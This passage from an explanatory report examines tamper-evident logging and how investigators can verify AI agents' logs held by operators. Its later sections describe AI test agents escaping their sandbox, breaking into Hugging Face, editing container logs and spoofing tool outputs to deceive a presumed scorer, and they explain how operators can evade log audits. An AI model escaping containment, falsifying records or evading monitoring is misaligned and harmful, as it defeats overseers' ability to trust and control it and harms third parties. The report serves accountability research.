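3. It replaces the key with *Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ)* and erases the old one.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 can't work out the keys for the first 500 entries. He can delete those entries but can't write replacements with valid codes. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can compute all the others, so it will detect the damage when it receives the log. This property is called forward security.

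Erasing old keys does little against an operator who had control from the start, because the operator can save the starting key before the machine erases it and later use it to write a completely new log with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's warning that these logs only work "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

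Schneier and Kelsey considered owners who might want to alter past log entries, such as the owner of an electronic wallet. The wallet's tamper-resistant hardware normally prevents its owner from getting the keys, but an ordinary server gives its operator no such barrier.

They also point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine doesn't need the scheme, because it can send each entry there immediately. Most servers that run AI agents have such a connection, so the main difficulty is finding someone else to receive the log.

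### Merkle trees

Sending complete logs to an outsider may reveal customers' data or trade secrets. A Merkle tree reduces a whole log to one digest, which the outsider can hold without learning what the entries contain. The example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* has four records:

```
          H
        /   \
      C       G
     / \     / \
    A   B   D   F
    |   |   |   |
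    1   2   3   4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of the four records. C is the hash of A and B together, G is the hash of D and F, and H is the hash of C and G, so changing any record changes H.

The tree also lets whoever holds the log prove that one record is in it without handing over the rest. To check record 3, an investigator who already has H needs only the record and the hashes F and C. The investigator hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result is H, record 3 was in the log when somebody computed H.

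A log of four records needs two hashes for this proof, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with about a million entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each:

*2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries*
*20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes*

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tree that can grow as entries arrive. They estimate that proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million might require 800 MB of data from a classic hash chain. Their prototype needed 3 KB for the same proof.

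In this design, the party that keeps the log is completely untrusted. After each new event, it must sign and publish the tree's latest top hash, and outside auditors collect these hashes. An auditor can demand proof that a particular event is in the log, or that today's log still contains everything in last week's. If the operator has gone back to an earlier point and started a different version of the log from there, it cannot produce the second kind of proof.

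Crosby and Wallach stress that the log needs frequent audits and at least one incorruptible auditor. If the operator knows that nobody will check a certain hash, it can change the events covered by that hash without being caught.

### Outside witnesses

An outside witness is somebody who holds a log's fingerprint, such as the last digest of a chain or the top hash of a tree. The witness need not be an official body. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended tamper-evident histories to several services that do not trust one another. Schneier and Kelsey similarly proposed that machines regularly record each other's latest digests in their own logs. An operator rewriting one log would then also have to change logs on other people's machines.

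A fingerprint, like a hash computed at a seizure, can't reveal changes made before it was computed, so an operator who deposits one at midnight can alter the day's entries until then. The operator can also destroy the log afterwards. The witness would still have proof that the log existed but couldn't recover its contents.

A witness who holds only a fingerprint also cannot tell whether the entries are true or complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, as are their hashes, signatures and deposited fingerprints, so no test that uses only these can distinguish the two histories.

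Zhao also reports an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that involved 28 false or missing entries in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, because it protected whatever the software wrote. A log kept outside that software showed all 28.

Crosby and Wallach's design has the same limitation, because they assume that programs behave correctly when they send events to the log. A company that runs both the agent and the log controls both sides of that exchange.

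### Proposals for AI agents

Several recent proposals apply these methods to agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the most thoroughly measured prototype. For each action, the prototype can record what the model proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and publishes a fingerprint on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain.

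Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The table shows how often the prototype detected each kind of change as they added protections:

| Change | Structured log only | With a hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
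| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The bottom row is the most relevant to an operator, who can rebuild both the chain and the trees to produce a second version of the log. Only the published fingerprints revealed that second version.

Recording each event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These cost estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices. At one event per second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to change an entry before publishing its fingerprint.

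Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their prototype does not guarantee a complete log, because an action that bypasses the recorder will not appear in it. They suggest that hardware attestation could one day help prove that every action went through an unmodified recorder.

They also note that a verifier has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, an operator could publish fingerprints of an honest log under one identity and of a sanitized log under another, then reveal whichever was more convenient. This would take planning, but it would be hard to detect without prior agreement on which identity counts.

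*aiAuthZ* (2026) instead puts the log on a separate machine, which decides whether an agent may use a tool and adds every decision to a hash chain. This keeps the log away from the agent, but an administrator with enough access can still rewrite the whole table, and only a fingerprint of the table kept outside the system would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* argues more generally that an append-only log the operator controls still requires people to trust the operator.

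*aiAuthZ* also shows how to fulfill requests to delete personal data from a tamper-evident log. The system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their digests, so the chain still verifies. An investigator who examines the log after the erasure may find valid proof that a decision took place, but not its details.

### Matching an agent's log to other people's records

The best way to find missing entries is to compare the agent's log with a record that somebody else wrote. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires prior approval of the recipient and the file. An auditor compares the agent's log, the approvals stored on an authorization server, and the deliveries logged by a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

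For one email, all three give the same recipient and attachment hash. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the authorization server has no record of an approval. If the server's records are complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would be much harder, because the auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval.

In a third comparison, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain is valid, but it lists three emails and the gateway recorded four. Zhao leaves open who sent the fourth because a person may have used the same account.

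Zhao treats the gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. That is reasonable if only the agent or its own team is under suspicion. If the firm itself is the suspect, all three records belong to the operator, and investigators need records from other organizations.

Suppose a company hands over its agent's log for a Monday morning. Investigators also get records from a file-sharing service, the company's internet provider and the separate company that runs the model. The following records are invented:

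| Company's agent log | File-sharing service | Internet provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14, uploaded `budget.xlsx`, 48 KB | 10:02:17, received the same file | 10:02:14, 52 KB sent to the service | The model requested the upload |
| No entry | 10:07:51, received `customers.csv`, 2.1 MB | 10:07:48, 2.2 MB sent to the service | The model requested the upload |
| 10:09:05, uploaded `summary.pdf`, 120 KB | No entry | No data sent to the service | The model requested the upload |

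The first row matches. The service's clock seems to be three seconds ahead, since the second row shows the same difference. The internet provider's figures are slightly higher because the connection adds some data. A match like this could bring the log entry to C4 on the C-Scale.

The second row is evidence that the company's log is incomplete. The service's record alone would not show whether the agent or an employee uploaded the customer file. The agent probably did, because the model provider's record shows a request for that upload in the model's output at about the same time.

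In the third row, the log records an upload that never reached the service. The model requested it, so the company probably did not invent the whole event. The upload may have failed, or the tool may have falsely reported success. Investigators would have to examine the tool before accusing anyone of editing the log.

Each outside record covers only part of the event. If the connection is encrypted, the internet provider can record the time, the addresses and the amount of data, but not the file's contents. Several computers in an office may share one address, so the address may not identify which computer connected. The service can identify the account and the file, but not necessarily the person or program using the account.

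Outside records may also disappear before investigators ask for them. Jeong and colleagues are less confident than Xu and colleagues that model providers keep conversations. They say a local app usually stores the conversation and resends it with each request, so the model provider typically does not keep a copy, although some services do. The app's API key, which identifies the customer's account, may still be on the disk, and investigators can give it to the provider when requesting records.

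An operator can make such comparisons harder by using an account investigators don't know about or sending data through a relay, but this requires planning ahead.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Laws can require companies to keep logs without requiring them to store copies with anyone else. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organization using the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 21 lets authorities request access to the logs that the provider controls.

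These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates to July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, Zhao gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

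Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does or which product contains it, so many general-purpose assistants may fall outside these rules. For a high-risk agent, OpenClaw's 24-hour runtime log would be far too short-lived to serve as the required record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. In September 2026, two more detailed standards were pending, an international one on AI logging in its final draft and a European one awaiting approval. The Act leaves the logs with the provider and the deployer, so the party under investigation may also be legally responsible for keeping the evidence.

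## Cases in which the operator held the records

An organization that has to hand over its own records has a chance to change them first. Investigators documented this unusually well at an anti-doping laboratory in Moscow. The same questions apply to the laboratory's database and an AI developer's logs: who held the data, who could change it, and what would expose a change?

### The Moscow laboratory's database

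In 2016, Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, alleged that Russia ran a state-sponsored doping programme. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in the dispute that followed, *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, an investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found a system for protecting Russian athletes. When a first test suggested that an athlete had taken a banned drug, the deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to save the athlete. The laboratory then did no further tests, reported the sample to WADA as negative and falsified its own database to match.

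WADA therefore already had records of these samples in its own reporting system, which the laboratory did not own. Those records could not serve as a check because the laboratory had supplied the false results in them.

In October 2017, a whistle-blower gave WADA an extract from the laboratory's database, covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. The extract contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. WADA wanted the original data to settle which athletes had really tested positive. In September 2018, WADA reinstated Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA receive an authentic copy of the database by the end of the year.

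The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) reports that Russia's Investigative Committee, a state body conducting its own criminal inquiry, controlled the data. RUSADA did not have it. A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on conditions. A team entered the laboratory on 10 January 2019 and spent a week copying more than 23 terabytes.

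Anyone who wanted to change the data had months of warning, plus another 24 days after the failed visit. WADA (2021) states in a legal note on the case that the Russian authorities deliberately deleted and manipulated parts of the data after WADA had set its condition, and that they continued while its team was making the copy. A hash of the finished copy would still have matched, because it can only reveal changes made after the hash was taken.

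### How an earlier copy exposed the changes

Examiners could compare the whistle-blower's extract with the 2019 copy. WADA's cautious statement of July 2019, quoted by the skiing news site FasterSkier, mentioned "some differences" between the two.

A difference between the two copies does not show which one is false. The Investigative Committee of Russia argued that nobody had established the origin or validity of the whistle-blower's copy, and that Rodchenkov and unidentified others had changed the laboratory's database to distort athletes' results. This objection would have been reasonable if the two copies had been the only evidence, since Rodchenkov was WADA's main source and a whistle-blower can also forge a database.

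Examiners therefore also had to look for signs of tampering in the 2019 data. The award lists 12 reports on this, seven of them by forensic experts from the University of Lausanne. WADA alleged that somebody had formatted disks, deleted backups of the database, replaced databases, removed tables and individual records, and securely erased files. Selected commands were also missing from the logs of what users had typed.

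These changes look a lot like the students' attempts to remove second-order traces. The tamperers may have been removing one trace after another when they ran out of time, although WADA's list does not give the order of events.

The dates were especially important because Rodchenkov could have made changes in 2015 but was unlikely to have made any in the laboratory three years later. WADA's compliance committee, quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, found significant deletions or alterations from December 2018 and January 2019. It also found that somebody had backdated computer systems and files to make the data look untouched since 2015.

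Somebody had also added fabricated messages to the database to frame Rodchenkov, according to WADA's legal note. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reports that backdating made some of the forged changes look like his work. The Russian authorities, who had held the original records, supplied further data in October 2019, and WADA's investigators found similar manipulation in it.

### What the tribunal decided

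RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data and argued that, in any case, it was not responsible. In December 2020, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that RUSADA had broken the rules by failing to get authentic data to WADA. The court imposed two years of sanctions, which were lighter than WADA had wanted, but said this did not validate the conduct of RUSADA or the Russian authorities.

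The Sports Integrity Initiative concludes from the decision that RUSADA was responsible for delivering authentic data even though it did not manipulate the data. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI developers. Investigators would then have to prove only that a log was false, not which employee, contractor or agent had falsified it.

The ruling could not restore the missing results. Inside the Games, a sports news site, reported that the tampering had materially prejudiced 145 of the 298 cases (49%) against the athletes with the most suspicious samples. A source told the site that some of these cases could be salvaged but many would fail. In the terms of Neale and colleagues' model, the destruction was visible but still complete enough to prevent many of the cases from succeeding.

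The earlier copy was more useful than a fingerprint of the database would have been, because a fingerprint could not have shown which results were missing. But the copy came from the results database, and WADA also needed the raw data from the testing instruments. This may partly explain why so many cases were in trouble despite the copy.

### A court order for data in memory

In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a US federal court had to decide whether an operator must preserve data that exists only in a server's memory, unlike the Moscow data, which was stored on disks for years.

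Film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a search engine that helped people find pirated films. The studios wanted to know which files users had requested and from which network addresses. TorrentSpy's web server could log this, but its operators had left logging off. Details of each request stayed in RAM for a few hours until newer data replaced them.

The operators argued that they had no records to hand over. In May 2007, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Chooljian held that data in RAM counts as "electronically stored information", which parties to a US civil case must preserve and produce if it is relevant. She ordered the operators to start keeping the request data and to produce it with users' addresses masked. She did not punish them for the data they had already lost, because they had believed in good faith that the law did not require them to keep it.

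District Judge Florence-Marie Cooper upheld the order in August. She stressed that it covered specific data in one case, where a judge had weighed the burden, and did not require every website to save the contents of its memory.

The decision supports the view that memory can contain evidence, but not that memory is more trustworthy than a log. The defendants didn't have to make a memory dump, and the simplest way for them to comply was to switch logging on. The studios would then have received an ordinary log file, written by software the defendants controlled.

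The studios could have tested such a log by visiting the site from known addresses, requesting particular files and checking whether those requests appeared. Investigators could do the same with an AI agent that accepts requests from the public. The test would catch an operator who deleted entries at random or switched logging off for hours at a time, but not one who removed only the entries that mattered.

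TorrentSpy responded by blocking visitors from the United States, which left little American traffic to record. In December 2007, Judge Cooper decided the case for the studios as a penalty for destroying evidence. She found that the operators had deleted or altered forum posts and file category names, among other things, and had given false testimony. Altering public pages is risky because anyone may have saved an earlier version.

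### The orders to keep ChatGPT logs

The question of preservation arose again, on a far larger scale, in copyright suits against OpenAI. *The New York Times* sued in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI held those records and normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

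On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection the following month. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

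Such an order changes what happens to an operator's logs from the day the judge signs it, but it cannot bring back conversations the operator has already erased. It also leaves the operator in charge of the records. In this case, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to edit them, because it had to remove personal details before handing them over.

Users may have their own copies of conversations, and the publishers had run tests of their own on ChatGPT. Neither would be much help in checking the sample. Suppose OpenAI had kept 20 billion conversations and a publisher had saved 1,000 of its own. A random sample of 20 million would include about one of them:

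*1,000 × (20 million ÷ 20 billion) = 1*

A random sample of records is a sensible way to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, but an investigator who wants to find out what one agent did on a particular day needs every record from that agent's account. The account's owner may be able to check those records against their own copies.

When experts examine evidence on the operator's premises, the operator can also erase their work, as happened earlier in the same litigation. OpenAI had provided two virtual machines on which the publishers' experts could search its training data. In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' work from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. The experts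 still lost a lot of work, and an operator that wanted to obstruct an inspection would have the same access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but this time the victim had its own records.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The disclosure describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which the company reported about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

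Much of this came from a test environment that a third party was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. The agents had taken it over and used it as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment. It then matched the actions in them to entries in its own platform logs.

The agents had full control of the rented environment and could have edited the logs there. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself, however, did not control the logs in either place. Hugging Face published its first account before hearing OpenAI's, so it could not have adjusted that account to match.

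The two companies' evidence then proved consistent. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal package server. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and it does not depend on trusting OpenAI.

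Hugging Face's records were less useful for explaining why the agents did it. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Outside investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that most were mainly looking for information about the program that would score them, although many were also interested in the solutions. Only OpenAI had the reasoning, so any account of the agents' motives depends on records the operator supplied.

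### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their two main sources were a copy of an improvised message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

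OpenAI supplied the records. The investigators could ask for more data and received it several times, but they could not retrieve anything from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

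Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

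To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, and these were clearly missing most of the activity. In a sample containing 15 messages about the attack, the investigators found the authors' transcripts for only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI later raised this to six.

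OpenAI then provided a much larger set, using a simple text search to find agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside it, a sample of 100 would contain no more than one of them only about 4% of the time:

*0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037*

The second set was therefore very probably almost complete. But this test is better at measuring large gaps than at finding small ones. There were about 63,000 messages on the board, not counting files. If an operator withheld the transcripts behind just 63 of them, or 0.1%, a sample of 100 would include one or more of those messages less than 10% of the time:

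*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095*

An operator could also remove an agent's messages and its transcript together, leaving nothing to match. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI did either. A stronger test would check whether each action in Hugging Face's logs appears in the transcripts, because OpenAI did not produce those logs. Wijk and colleagues compared at least one fact this way. The transcripts agree with Hugging Face that the agents lost their access on 13 July.

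Opinions differ on whether this was enough access. Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI was forthcoming and had set a good precedent. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

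According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough inquiry must include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. In this case, the investigators read nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but could not run the main model. How the behaviour arose in training was outside their scope.

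### Genuine transcripts with false results

The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so some edited or deleted log files inside their containers, the isolated environments where they worked. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators later read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism outside the containers.

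The agents had more success interfering with tool calls. Some got out of their containers and tampered with the software that carried out their commands. At first they could only add false text to the start of a command's output. Later they found ways to suppress the real output and to run a different command from the one in the transcript. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

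Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. More careful spoofing would have been harder to spot, and their search missed some examples they found by other means.

OpenAI's transcripts were therefore well protected against editing by the agents, but not against false input, which a hash chain would also have failed to detect.

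Agents may have been able to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the copy in any important way, though they had no transcripts from the last days before it was made.

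| Record | Who held it | Who could have changed it | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and possibly agents with administrator-level access | The agents' logs on the rented environment |
| The agents' logs on the rented environment | The Modal customer, then Hugging Face | The agents, until Hugging Face retrieved the logs | Hugging Face's platform logs |
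| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the agents by faking tool results | Hugging Face's logs, for actions that reached its systems |
| Message board | OpenAI | OpenAI, and possibly the agents | Very little, since most messages never left OpenAI |
| Files in the storage account | Organization 1 | Anyone with the account's credentials, including the agents | Credentials that Hugging Face recognized |

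The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a web server's reply, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

### Did anyone copy the memory?

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions copying memory. Hugging Face says it rebuilt the compromised machines, which would have erased whatever was in their RAM. OpenAI says it preserved files and reinstalled compromised machines from clean copies. When OpenAI had taken an earlier version of the package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage. The outside investigators worked from copied files and transcripts.

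This was a sensible way to stop an attack, and there was probably little left to copy by the time OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in. Most of the important ones had stopped running eight days before that, early on 12 July. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, so routinely dumping the memory of all their machines would have been a huge task.

A memory dump might have helped in investigating the spoofed tool calls. The programs that intercepted commands were running in the background on the agents' virtual machines, and a dump taken from outside those machines could have captured them. But somebody would have had to take it during the run, before anyone had identified the problem, and it would still have come from OpenAI's own infrastructure.

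The agents did copy some memory. OpenAI reports that on 11 July one of them exploited a flaw to retrieve a small piece of a Hugging Face server's working memory.

OpenAI may also have missed an earlier chance to collect evidence. On 27 June, its staff investigated unusual network activity and traced it to the same type of test, in which agents were already using the package server as a message board. They let the test continue. OpenAI's switch to a fresh server on 6 July wiped the old messages from the live system. The messages may survive in the storage that OpenAI preserved, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch.

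### The cases nobody hears about

Case reports cover only detected tampering, so nobody knows how many altered records investigators have accepted as genuine. If WADA had not received the earlier copy of the Moscow database, and the tamperers had spent another month cleaning up, investigators might have accepted the altered version.

The cases that come to light are easy to misread because they leave out the operators who were never caught. Imagine that 100 operators falsify their records. Outsiders hold an earlier copy of the records in ten of these cases and use it to expose nine of the operators. Of the other 90 operators, two get caught through their own mistakes. The public then learns of 11 cases, nine of which (82%) were exposed using an earlier copy. Somebody who read only the case reports might conclude that such copies are common and that tamperers usually get caught, when outsiders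 had copies in only ten of the 100 cases and 89 operators got away with it.

In known cases, the operator also tends to face a determined opponent with money to spend. WADA commissioned a year of forensic work, and film studios and newspapers can afford long lawsuits. A person harmed by a company's AI agent may have no earlier copy of the records and no money to hire experts.

Case reports can show that a method of tampering is practical, since someone has used it, and can identify evidence that exposed it at least once. They cannot provide a detection rate. If a report found no tampering, the operator may have been honest or may have hidden the tampering well.
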